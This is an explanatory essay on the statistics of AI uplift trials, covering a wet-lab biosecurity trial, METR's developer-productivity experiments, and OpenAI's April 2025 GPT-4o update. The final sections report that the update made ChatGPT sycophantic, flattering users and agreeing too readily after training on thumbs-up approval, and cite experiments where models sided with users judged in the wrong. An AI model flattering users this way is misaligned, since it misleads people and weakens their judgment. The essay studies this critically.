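Hong and colleagues recalculated the trial's power from the base rate they observed, 6.6%, and expressed the effect as an odds ratio (the odds are the probability of success divided by the probability of failure). Doubling the odds would raise the success rate to 12.3%. The trial had about 36% power to detect that, and probably less, because Fisher's exact test is stricter than the approximations behind most power calculations. Tripling the odds would raise the success rate to 17.4%, which the trial had about 73% power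 to detect. Combining the observed base rate with a hypothetical effect is legitimate, but using the observed effect as well would only restate the P-value.

The sample that would give 80% power to detect a doubling of the odds depends heavily on the base rate:

| Success rate without AI | Success rate if AI doubles the odds | People needed per arm (one-sided test) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 66.7% | 105 |
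| 18.8% (the plan) | 31.7% | 138 |
| 12% (the forecasters' median) | 21.4% | 190 |
| 6.6% (the trial) | 12.3% | 315 |
| 1% | 2.0% | 1,900 |

At the trial's base rate, a two-sided test would need about 400 people per arm. The table also shows that the low completion rate, which the researchers blame for the lack of power, was only part of the problem. The plan assumed that AI would nearly triple the odds of success, so the trial was likely to miss moderate effects from the start. Even at the planned base rate of 18.8%, it would have had only about 58% power to detect a doubling.

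### Pooling the tasks

The individual tasks had more successes than the full set, so the researchers combined the task results in a Bayesian model. The model started from a range of plausible effects, called the prior, and updated it with the data. It assumed that the effects of AI on the five tasks were different but related, so it pulled each task's estimate towards the average, most strongly where there was least data. It also allowed for differences in participants' ability.

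AI multiplies the success rate on a typical task of this kind by an estimated 1.42. Given the model and its prior, there is a 95% probability that the true ratio is between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval) and an 85.5% probability that it is above 1. The estimate for the core tasks was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

Pooling makes good use of scarce data, but the researchers chose this analysis after seeing that completion rates were low. They compared four versions of the model and picked the one that best predicted held-out data, though the other three gave similar pooled estimates. A stronger assumption is that five tasks are enough to estimate how much the effect of AI varies across laboratory tasks. The pooled estimate also gives weight to the pipetting warm-up, where over three-quarters of both groups succeeded and AI had little room to help. The estimate is best read as a summary of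 these five tasks, and is weak evidence of whether AI would help a novice complete a whole project.

Participants could attempt virus production only after succeeding at cell culture, so some of AI's apparent advantage in virus production may come from the earlier task. Among people who had passed cell culture, about 26% of the AI group and 21% of the internet group produced the virus, a smaller relative gap than in the full groups. This second comparison could be biased despite the randomisation, because AI may have changed which people passed cell culture.

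### What the forecasters expected

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict them. The median forecasts, which Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, compare with the outcome, were all too high:

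| Median forecast | Internet only | AI and internet | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% | 2.3 |
| Superforecasters | 8% | 16% | 2.0 |
| Virologists | 30% | 40% | 1.3 |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% | 0.8 |

The superforecasters predicted the success rates most accurately, and the virologists, who know the work best, were furthest off. The order was different for the effect of AI. The virologists expected the smallest relative gain, and their ratio of 1.3 is close to the pooled Bayesian estimate. They went wrong by expecting novices to find the work much easier than they did. With groups this small, none of the differences between types of forecaster is statistically significant.

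Three months later, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. One question asked for the probability of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. When the forecasters imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet group succeeded, the median rose to 0.7%. They therefore regarded the trial as relevant to the risk, though a fivefold higher success rate with AI only about doubled their estimate. For an actual repeat, they expected 7% of the AI group to succeed with the models of 2026 and 11% with those of 2030.

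### How reassuring is the null result?

Righetti, a co-author of the trial, calls the result very informative. It surprised most of the forecasters and settled an argument about how well novices manage without AI. The confidence interval supports this view when the effect is measured in percentage points. It runs from 9.9 points fewer successes with AI to 6.9 points more, which excludes both the 21.6-point gain the team planned for and the 15-point gap between the forecasters' medians. Active Site similarly concludes, with some confidence, that AI had no large effect.

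The same data are much less reassuring in relative terms, because they are consistent with AI multiplying a novice's chance of success by as much as 2.6. If a thousand people were attempting this work for malicious ends, with the same base rate as in the trial, an increase from 6.6% to 12.3% would mean 57 more successes. The trial would miss an effect of that size nearly two times out of three, so it cannot rule one out.

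Another objection is that the trial studied the wrong people. Experts know what to ask a model and can recognise a bad answer, so they may benefit sooner than novices. If companies tighten their safeguards only after novices succeed, they may act too late. Some past attackers also had scientific training. The counterargument is that there are far more novices than experts, so even a small gain per novice could matter more overall. Neither side has much data. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026), in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, suggest that people with some university biology may gain more than complete beginners, and recommend reporting results separately by level of expertise. In the trial, prior biology experience did not noticeably change the effect of AI on cell culture, but no participant had much experience.

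Trials with experts would be harder to run. A postdoctoral researcher and a professor with 20 years of practice differ far more than two beginners do, and this variation would hide a modest effect in a small trial. To reduce this problem, each expert could do two matched tasks, one with AI and one without, in random order. Comparing each person with themselves makes the estimate more precise, just as giving two models the same benchmark questions does.

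The trial may also understate what AI could do for a determined novice. Hong and colleagues warn against treating its result as a worst-case estimate. About 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although models can comment on photographs of experiments, and both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource. People who used AI more were not significantly more successful at cell culture, but that comparison is not randomised, and people who were struggling may have asked more questions. The trial used models from mid-2025, which the companies have since replaced several times.

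### Computer tasks and bench work

A study of the same generation of models had very different results for work done on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. The odds ratio for accuracy with AI, compared with the internet alone, was 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87), which the abstract wrongly describes as "4.16 times more accurate". Adjusted accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and just over 17% with AI, or roughly three and a half times as high.

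This base rate is close to the wet-lab trial's, which allows a rough check on whether low power alone could explain the different results. An odds ratio of 4.16 would have raised the wet-lab success rate from 6.6% to about 23%, and the trial had more than 80% power to detect that increase. It would therefore probably have detected an effect as large as the one on computer tasks.

Zhang and colleagues' design is weaker than the wet-lab trial's. Ten people without a science background did all the written tasks, switching between AI and no AI across tasks in a fixed pattern, while 47 people with a science background did the coding tasks and mostly attempted one each. The result for the written tasks therefore depends on how typical those ten people are. Some participants had experience testing AI models, which novices usually lack. A few found exam questions posted online, so the researchers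 stopped collecting data early on one benchmark.

AI did not improve scores on one of the eight task sets, a long virology problem in which both groups received the key research paper at the start (the averages were 0.53 with AI and 0.58 without). This may be due to chance or to a fault in the task, whose instructions accidentally left out a required section. If not, much of the gain on the other task sets may have come from AI finding information that novices could not find on their own. Laboratory work involves other obstacles besides finding information. Chan and colleagues conclude from studies like these that AI helps mainly with digital work and that practical skill remains a substantial barrier, although they also cite a later analysis according to which this barrier is overstated.

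A pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory shows how little a very small trial can establish. Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, randomly assigned ten employees with no laboratory experience to use either OpenAI's o1 and the internet or the internet alone. On the first attempt, three of the five participants with AI completed the work, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. With one success in the control group, the result would have been statistically significant only if all five participants with AI had succeeded. Experts also helped participants who were stuck, which narrows the gap a trial can find.

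Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that uplift studies should give up on statistical power and aim for rich description, because people vary too much and outcomes are too hard to measure. Their pilot did reveal things that a success rate would hide, such as an earlier version of the chatbot repeatedly telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. But randomisation and larger samples are meant to deal with variation between people, and description alone cannot show whether AI contributed to the three successes. A more useful proposal is to split the work into segments and have everyone attempt each one, even if they failed the one before. That would have helped in Active Site's trial, where people who failed cell culture never reached virus production.

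### Using uplift trials to decide on safeguards

AI companies already rely on trials with novices. According to Zhang and colleagues, Anthropic's internal trials contributed to its decision to release Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards in May 2025. They add that earlier uplift studies sometimes had only 8 to 10 participants. Readers outside the companies often cannot judge the quality of this work. One of the 16 practitioners whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed complained that a model card, the document a developer publishes with a new model, may omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice exam or planned a project. Three of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews will probably remain unpublished for commercial or security reasons.

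Organizations also use "uplift" in different ways. Kelly and colleagues point out that Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute use it mostly for help to people with harmful aims, whereas OpenAI has used it for improvements from one model version to the next. A reader who compares uplift results in two system cards may therefore be comparing different quantities.

To keep the internet group from using AI, Active Site issued its own laptops and blocked chatbots on the devices and the network. Four of the 76 people in that group still reported occasional AI use, but excluding them changed none of the conclusions. Other researchers offer an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay. Changes to the models during a study are harder to prevent. OpenAI released GPT-5 about two weeks before Active Site's trial ended, and everyone in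 the AI group got access to it, so the trial measured the effect of a mixture of models. Paskov and colleagues suggest that developers keep fixed versions available to researchers for the length of a study.

No such remedy exists for the choice of participants. Seven of the 16 studies aimed to assess worst-case misuse, but researchers cannot recruit terrorists, so they use students paid by the hour. Nobody knows how much a real attacker's motivation would change the result. The interviewees also noted that a study can cover only a few of the routes an attacker might take. Finding no uplift on one route is little evidence about the others.

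Kelly and colleagues propose 33 guidelines for trials of this kind, including keeping the model version fixed, monitoring what the control group uses and recruiting enough people to detect the effect of interest. They also define four levels of openness, in which researchers first disclose what they did, then share their data and code, then let an independent party check them, and finally show that the result holds when others repeat the work. Active Site published its registration, analysis plan and code. The 0.5% significance threshold would be the hardest guideline to follow, because detecting a doubling of the odds at Active Site's base rate would take about 680 people per arm.

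That threshold protects against false alarms, but in a safety trial, missing a real effect may do more harm. A better design would first set a non-inferiority margin, here the largest gain from AI that regulators or developers could tolerate. With a margin of 5 percentage points, a base rate of 6.6% and no true effect of AI, a trial would need about 300 people per arm for an 80% chance of ruling out a gain above the margin. Active Site's trial had about 76 per arm, too few to do this reliably, and its interval extends beyond 5 points.

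Trials of that size would take longer than developers usually allow. A company typically has a few days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it, and four new frontier models came out while Active Site's trial was running. Righetti proposes running large trials about twice a year and using them to check the faster benchmarks that companies apply to each release. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for one leading biology benchmark. Most of the trial's cost was fixed, so testing an additional model would be fairly cheap. People who can run such a study are harder to find than the money. Righetti's schedule also relies on developers being able to tighten a model's safeguards after release. They can't do this for a model whose weights anyone can download, so the trial would have to take place before release.

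## METR's trials of AI coding tools

In the wet-lab trial, each participant belonged to one group and either succeeded or failed, so 153 people provided little information. Randomising tasks instead of people can provide more information from fewer participants. METR has used this design twice to measure whether AI tools speed up experienced programmers. In early 2025, 16 developers completed 246 tasks and took 19% longer on those where they could use AI. A second round, which began in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools, suggested a speed-up, but METR judged the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI.

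### The first round

Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited people who had contributed to large open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix or features to add, and broke up any that would take more than two hours. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss decided whether AI was allowed. Some earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed tasks, which an AI tool can increase by making code wordier or by encouraging people to split their work into smaller pieces. Because the developers in this trial listed their tasks before the coin toss, AI could not lengthen the list.

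When AI was allowed, developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Developers reported their own times, including time spent on changes reviewers requested. Misreporting is unlikely to explain the result, because on tasks with screen recordings the slowdown was 25% by recorded times and 24% by reported times. The recordings also showed developers using AI on 3 of 54 tasks where it wasn't allowed and not using it on about a sixth of the tasks where it was. The 19% slowdown is therefore the effect of allowing AI, which may differ from the effect of using it.

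### Randomising tasks within developers

METR tossed a coin for each task, so each developer worked under both conditions and served as their own comparison. If METR had instead given AI to eight of the 16 developers, a few fast programmers in one group could have distorted the result.

If a fifth of the variation in completion times came from differences between developers (an invented figure), then with about 15 tasks each, randomising developers instead of tasks would have more than doubled the standard error. METR would have needed about 77 developers to recover the lost precision.

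The forecasts also made the estimate more precise. Among tasks without AI, the correlation between forecast and actual time was 0.59. Adjusting for the forecasts therefore removes about a third of the variance, which improves precision as much as adding about 50% more tasks. The adjustment also removed most of the differences between developers, so the gain from randomising tasks instead of developers was probably smaller for METR than in the example.

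The design gives a precise estimate for these 16 people, but they are a small sample of all experienced developers. Developers also chose the order of their tasks after the coin toss, so anyone who saved the AI tasks for the end of the day, when they were tired, would have made work with AI look slower. None reported doing so, though Becker and colleagues could not rule it out.

### From completion times to a percentage

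The trial's estimate comes from a regression on the logarithm of completion time:

log T = α + β × AI + δ × log F + ε

T is the time a task took, AI is 1 if AI was allowed and 0 otherwise, F is the forecast time without AI, and ε is everything else that affected the time. The percentage change in time from allowing AI is e^β − 1, so a β of 0.174 means tasks took 19% longer. Without adjusting for the forecast, tasks with AI took 34% longer on average. By chance, those tasks were also somewhat harder, with an average forecast of 116 minutes against 106 for the others, and the regression corrects for this.

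Using logarithms assumes that AI changes completion times by the same proportion on short and long tasks. Reading the result as a change in average time also assumes that AI doesn't change the spread of the errors. An assistant that sometimes finishes a job at once and sometimes wastes an hour could break this second assumption. Suppose log times are normally distributed, and AI raises their standard deviation from 0.6 to 0.8 without changing the median time. Then β is zero, but the average time rises by 15%. Becker and colleagues checked the errors and found the assumptions reasonable.

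The trial estimated that AI made tasks take 19% longer, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer. A more cautious method, which resamples developers as well as tasks, gave a somewhat wider interval, and it would take little widening to include zero. The original interval also implies that the trial had 80% power only to detect effects of at least about 25% more time or 20% less. An estimated slowdown had to reach about 17% to be significant, so if AI slowed these developers only slightly, any significant estimate of the slowdown would be too large. The evidence that AI slowed them at all is fairly good, but the 19% figure, which people quote most often, is much less certain.

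### What the developers believed

Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%. Afterwards they estimated that it had cut it by 20%, which is about 40 percentage points from the measured effect. The experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists predicting a 39% reduction and 54 machine learning specialists predicting 38%. Nate Rush, one of the trial's leaders, told Davison in an interview in *Does AI really make coding faster?* that the study does not fully explain the gap.

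The developers were better at ranking tasks by how much time AI would save. On tasks where they forecast that AI would save at least a third of the time, AI did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the forecast saving shrank. Their ability to rank tasks mattered in the second round, when developers began choosing which tasks to submit.

Becker and colleagues looked at 21 possible explanations for the slowdown and found evidence for five, including the developers' familiarity with their own code and the unreliability of the AI's suggestions, fewer than 44% of which the developers accepted. They warn that the trial was too small to test so many subgroups. For example, the one developer with more than 50 hours of Cursor experience seemed to work about 25% faster with AI, but a second developer later told METR that they had more than 100 hours, and including this person moved the estimate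 to roughly zero.

### Company trials that found gains

Three experiments, at Microsoft, Accenture and another large firm, had reached a very different result. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) pooled them. Of the 4,867 developers in the experiments, a randomly chosen group got access to GitHub Copilot, an assistant that suggests code as people type. Those who used it completed 26% more tasks, with a standard error of about 10 points. If hours and the size of tasks stayed the same, that would mean 21% less time per task, so chance alone does not easily explain the difference from METR's result.

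However, the company experiments counted pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code, and a developer with an assistant might split the same work into more of them. METR timed tasks that already existed. The company experiments also found larger gains among less experienced developers, whereas METR studied people who knew their projects unusually well. Cui and colleagues tested older models, which should have made a speed-up less likely, so progress in AI can't explain why they found one and METR did not.

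The comparison also shows how much the unit of randomisation matters for power. The company experiments included 4,867 developers, but their standard error was no smaller than that of METR's trial, which randomised 246 tasks. This is because developers vary widely in how many pull requests they submit, and not everyone who got access to Copilot used it.

The size of an effect can differ many times over depending on the outcome measured, even within one dataset. According to IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?*, researchers at MIT and Wharton used data on more than 100,000 developers and linked AI agents that edit code alongside them to 741% more lines of code, 65% more pull requests and 20% more software releases. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times and found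 that gains in coding only partly carried through to finished software. With AI agents, code review took longer and a larger share of changes needed revision. A single average over such studies would therefore mix answers to different questions. *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) gathered 14 productivity studies, ten of them randomised, and reports that their designs vary substantially.

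### The second round

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's repeat of the trial. Ten of the original developers returned, and 47 new ones joined from a more varied set of projects. Together they worked on more than 800 tasks. METR paid $50 an hour, down from $150 in the first trial.

| Group | Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% interval |
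|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second round, returning | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second round, new | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Neither result from the second round is statistically significant. Judging by the width of the intervals, the trial had 80% power to detect a saving of about 33% among the returning developers and 16% among the new ones. The change from +19% to −18% is larger than chance would usually produce, but the first figure comes from all 16 original developers and the second from only ten of them, who worked on different tasks for a third of the pay.

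METR had more serious reasons for distrusting these numbers. A growing share of developers declined to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Random assignment still gives a fair comparison for the developers who joined, so this is a problem of external validity. Those who declined probably expected the most benefit from AI, and if they were right, the estimate understates the benefit for developers in general.

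Of the developers who did take part, 30% to 50% said in METR's survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 without it. Withholding these tasks makes the estimated speedup too low for a developer's whole workload, though the estimate remains valid for the tasks they submitted.

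Developers abandoned some tasks after the coin toss, which threatens internal validity. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks assigned to the no-AI condition, and one finished none of them. Suppose each condition has 100 tasks, and developers abandon ten of the no-AI tasks, which would have taken five hours each, while the other 90 take two hours each. The true no-AI average is 2.3 hours, but the recorded average is 2.0. If tasks with AI average 1.84 hours, AI saves 20% of the time, but the recorded saving is 8%. Adjusting for forecasts helps only if the abandoned tasks were forecast to be long. In the first round, developers left seven no-AI tasks and six AI tasks unfinished after agreeing to do them, and those who finished everything still took 21% longer with AI.

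The lower pay probably made developers less willing to give up AI, which would strengthen the other biases in the same direction. It also makes the rounds harder to compare, because the pay, the tools and most of the participants all changed at once.

Running several AI agents at once makes it harder to measure how long a task takes. A developer who sets an agent to work and turns to something else may not know how many minutes to report. Counting the whole wait makes AI look slower than it is, while counting only the minutes of typing leaves out the time lost switching between jobs. Some developers also reported that the quality of their finished work differed between conditions, for example in how many tests they wrote, and it is unclear which way this biases the results.

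METR (2026) thinks the measured speed-up is likely a lower bound on the true one. It also thinks AI likely sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data very weak evidence for the size of the increase. It adds that selection seems to affect only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the bias.

### Bounding the missing tasks

Nobody can measure the effect of AI on tasks that never entered the trial, but a simple sensitivity analysis shows how much they could change the result. If w is the share of the workload that developers withheld, the saving on all tasks is

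(1 − w) × saving on submitted tasks + w × saving on withheld tasks

Suppose the trial measures a saving of 5%, developers withhold a fifth of their work, and AI would cut the time for that fifth by 60%. The overall saving is 0.8 × 5% + 0.2 × 60%, or 16%. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Share withheld | AI cuts withheld time by 30% | By 60% | By 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 7.5% | 10.5% | 13.5% |
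| 20% | 10% | 16% | 22% |
| 40% | 15% | 27% | 39% |

If a fifth of tasks were withheld and AI did not slow those tasks down, the overall saving lies between 4% and 24%, before allowing for sampling error. The lower bound is for no time saved on the withheld tasks, and the upper bound is for all of it saved. Applying the 16% scenario to the whole interval for new developers gives savings of about 5% to 24%. That range excludes zero only because of the assumed 60% saving on the withheld tasks.

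The share of work withheld has to be measured in the hours the work would take without AI, because a few long tasks can outweigh many short ones. Suppose that without AI, a developer has 19 tasks that take two hours each and one that takes 20 hours, and that AI cuts the long task to two hours. Withholding the long task leaves out 34% of the hours. If AI saves 5% of the time on the other tasks, the true saving across all 20 is also 34%. METR's survey counted the developers who withheld something, which is weak evidence of how many hours they withheld.

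In the first round, developers could tell which tasks AI would help with most, so AI would probably have saved more time on the withheld tasks than on the rest. But they overestimated the savings by about 40 percentage points, so if a developer expects AI to cut the time on a task by 60%, the true figure may be much lower.

In *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, the blogger TFD (2026) used METR's published data to examine how time savings varied across tasks and developers. AI reduced task time by 6% overall, by 12% on tasks where developers had forecast a saving of at least an hour, and by 5% on the others. The developer who benefited most saved an estimated 25%. TFD estimated an overall saving of about 20% by assuming that half of the tasks and developers were missing from the data and resembled the high end of those observed.

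This supports the view that developers held back the tasks on which AI helps most, but it is weak evidence for the size of the effect. TFD tried several cut-offs, chose the one-hour threshold partly because it produced a larger difference, and did not calculate the uncertainty. The savings on withheld tasks could also exceed the highest saving observed, since developers withheld those tasks because they expected AI to help more with them. TFD presents the 20% as a rough exercise, not as a correction of METR's estimate.

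### Which tasks should count

Adding the withheld tasks back at their full no-AI time raises another problem, because a developer without AI might have left a 20-hour task undone. In a note on definitions, METR (2026) distinguishes the speed-up on old tasks, which people would do without AI, from the speed-up on new tasks, which they choose once they have AI. The gain in the value of their work normally lies between the two.

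In METR's example, an engineer spends half of an eight-hour day writing documents, which take an hour each, and half on pull requests, which take five hours by hand and one hour with AI. Without AI, the engineer produces four documents and 0.8 of a pull request. AI would cut the time for that work to 4.8 hours, a speed-up of 67%. With AI, the engineer produces four documents and four pull requests, which would have taken 24 hours by hand, so the speed-up on those tasks is 200%. If the engineer values a balanced mix of the two (METR uses the square root of their product), the value of the day's work rises by 124%.

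All three figures are correct for the same engineer using the same tool. METR suspects that the tasks in its trials fall somewhere between old and new, because developers listed them knowing that AI existed but that they might have to work without it. The estimand therefore changes with people's habits, even if the instructions to participants stay the same.

### METR's alternatives

METR has proposed several alternatives. Shorter, better-paid experiments would give developers less reason to refuse to take part or to withhold tasks, and would keep the comparison with no AI. But they would cost more each year as working without AI falls further behind working with it. Randomly assigning each developer to work with or without AI for the whole trial would remove the reason to withhold particular tasks. However, developers would be less willing to give up AI entirely than to give it up half the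 time, and the trial would lose the statistical power that comes from comparing each developer's work with and without AI.

Records of ordinary work avoid refusals. Using 5,305 transcripts from seven of its own staff, METR (2026) had an AI model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimates were about 1.5 to 13 times the time actually spent, depending on the person. METR treats these figures as soft upper limits, because people mostly use AI where they expect it to help and the model tended to overestimate the time people would need. In eight pull requests by one person, about 47% of the estimated time was for work that this person would not have done without AI. The person with the highest ratio also ran the most agents at once, which a trial that times individual tasks may miss.

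Surveys are easier still to run, but they depend on people's own estimates of AI's effect, which were wrong in the first round. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how AI affected their work. The median estimates were that AI made them three times as fast but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's employees, who knew that the earlier estimates had differed from the measurements, reported the smallest gains in value. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain on two measures. METR could check the public work of two of them, and judged that both had exaggerated.

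Self-reported gains have since grown much larger. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR reported in November 2026 that Anthropic employees using the company's best internal model felt about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Over the past year, Anthropic's benchmark scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, and METR attributed most of that acceleration to AI. The first figure is for individual work and the second is for the company's pace of progress, and no trial has tested the 12-fold gain.

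METR has since tried having everyone work on the same task instead. In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), participants had eight hours of their own working time to speed up a script for fine-tuning an AI model. METR randomly assigned them to use either Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or its newer model Fable 5. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to match what the Opus group achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This design let every participant use AI and prevented them from withholding tasks.

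The pilot lacks two strengths of the earlier trials. Each person works with only one model, so differences between people no longer cancel out, and a single script cannot represent research work in general. The speed-up also depends on where progress levels off. If the Opus group improved little in its last few hours, a slightly better result from Fable 5 would appear as a large time saving. The estimand has also changed from the effect of having AI to the effect of having a newer model, which is easier to test now that few developers will work without AI.

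## The A/B test that missed ChatGPT's sycophancy

METR's second trial suffered because many developers refused to work without AI. Companies that test changes on their own users seldom have this problem, since people mostly use whichever version they get. In April 2025 OpenAI tested an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on a small number of users. They liked it, and OpenAI released it to everyone. Three days later OpenAI began withdrawing the update because it had made the chatbot sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. Nothing suggests that the randomisation failed. The test compared how much users liked the two versions and how often they came back, and the new version was probably better on those outcomes.

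### How a product A/B test works

An A/B test randomly assigns each user to the current version of a product (the control) or the new one, and users normally stay in the same arm throughout. The company then compares averages between the two arms. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, users' choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. Thumbs data come only from users who choose to click, and a side-by-side choice concerns one reply at one moment. Usage data cover everyone in the test, but people may return to a chatbot because it solved their problem or because it didn't.

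Even a simple usage metric can mislead. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes a system that improves chat models in production and tests every model update on engagement breadth (the share of users who are active) and engagement depth (how much active users use the product). Suppose each arm has 1,000 users. In the control arm, 400 are active for an average of 60 minutes. The update keeps all of them at 60 minutes and attracts 100 more, who stay for 20 minutes each. Breadth rises from 40% to 50%, but depth falls from 60 to 52 minutes, although nobody used the product less. Depth excludes people based on what they did after randomisation, the same flaw as in the wet-lab analysis of participants with good attendance.

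The last ingredient is a launch rule. For example, a company might release an update if its main metric rises significantly and no guardrail metric (a measure that should not get worse) falls significantly. The guardrail condition is weak because a small test seldom finds a significant fall in any metric. Setting a non-inferiority margin for each guardrail metric would be stricter.

### The update of April 2025

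OpenAI builds an update from many small changes to training. During reinforcement learning, the model writes replies, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Other changes involved fresher data and ChatGPT's memory, which lets it draw on a user's earlier conversations.

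*What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) uses interviews with more than 40 current and former employees to describe how the company chose the final version. Engineers made many candidates, kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety, and A/B tested those on some users. A version called HH won. Four employees said that users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back to it daily. OpenAI's offline evaluations, which score a model's replies to fixed sets of prompts, also looked good.

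OpenAI also has staff try each model by hand. One member of the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said that the team had found HH "off", and three employees said that the team had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI says only that some testers felt something was slightly wrong, and that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in the hands-on tests. In both accounts, the company put users' favourable response ahead of its testers' doubts.

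The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI had decided the model's behaviour was unacceptable. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before each conversation. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

The previous version, GG, was sycophantic too, as OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman acknowledged. An A/B test cannot reveal sycophancy that was already there, because it compares each update only with the version before it. If ten successive updates each raised the share of sycophantic replies by half a percentage point, from 5% to 10% overall, every one might pass. A company can catch this drift by setting an absolute limit on the share of sycophantic replies or by keeping a small group of users on an old version for comparison.

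### Approval as a surrogate

OpenAI wanted to know whether the update was good for its users, and approval and return visits took the place of that outcome. A surrogate metric of this kind works as long as changes to the product affect the surrogate and the real outcome in the same way. In a toy model, approval and welfare both depend on how useful a reply is, but flattery affects them in opposite directions:

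approval = usefulness + flattery

welfare = usefulness − flattery

If past updates changed only usefulness, approval and welfare rose and fell together, so a company checking its records would have found approval to be an excellent surrogate for welfare. But an update that adds 1 unit of usefulness and 3 of flattery raises approval by 4 and lowers welfare by 2. Statisticians call this reversal the surrogate paradox.

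Training on thumbs-up data makes these updates more likely, because the model learns whatever raises approval, including flattery. Picking the candidate with the best user metrics also makes them more likely. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026), a report on a workshop with experts from 15 online platforms, gives a simpler example. Suppose that in past experiments, changes that kept users active on day 7 also kept them active on day 60. A team that then sends everyone a notification every seven days will raise day-7 activity without necessarily changing day-60 activity.

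The A/B test could have measured sycophancy with a small sample. Suppose 5% of the old model's replies were sycophantic, and the new model was no worse. About 5,900 replies per arm, each from a different user, would then give an 80% chance of ruling out a rise of more than 1 percentage point, if that was the most OpenAI would accept. Rarer harms need larger samples. OpenAI later found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Detecting a doubling of that rate would take about 34,000 users per arm, or several times more if the classifier raised many false alarms. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reports that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so OpenAI had enough users for either test. Its release process included no evaluation of sycophancy, although its competitor Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

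It is less clear why a version that won its test drew so many complaints. The journalist Kelsey Piper, quoted in Fortune, guessed that people prefer flattering answers in side-by-side comparisons but find them irritating when they are everywhere. This doesn't explain why test users also came back more often. Perhaps most people liked the update and the critics were a vocal minority. If so, the complaints are weak evidence of the average user's opinion and no evidence of whether the flattery was harming people who enjoyed it.

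### Experiments on sycophantic replies

*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) measured approval and one kind of harm in the same randomised experiments. In an initial comparison of responses to requests for advice, 11 AI models endorsed the user's past or planned actions 49% more often than humans did. The models also sided with the writer 51% of the time on 2,000 Reddit posts where forum members had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

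Three preregistered experiments followed, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In studies 2a and 2b, people imagined being in one of four conflicts, each adapted from a post whose writer the forum had blamed, and read a reply that either endorsed their behaviour or criticised it. In study 3 they discussed a real conflict from their own past with a live chatbot for eight turns. Chance decided whether that chatbot was sycophantic. Participants then answered on scales from 1 to 7. The table shows how much the sycophantic version changed the average answer, with 95% intervals for the live chat:

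| Outcome | Study 2a (804 people) | Study 2b (801 people) | Study 3, live chat (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Felt they were in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 (0.81 to 1.26) |
| Willing to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 (−0.75 to −0.22) |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 (0.27 to 0.66) |
| Would use the adviser again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 (0.33 to 0.88) |

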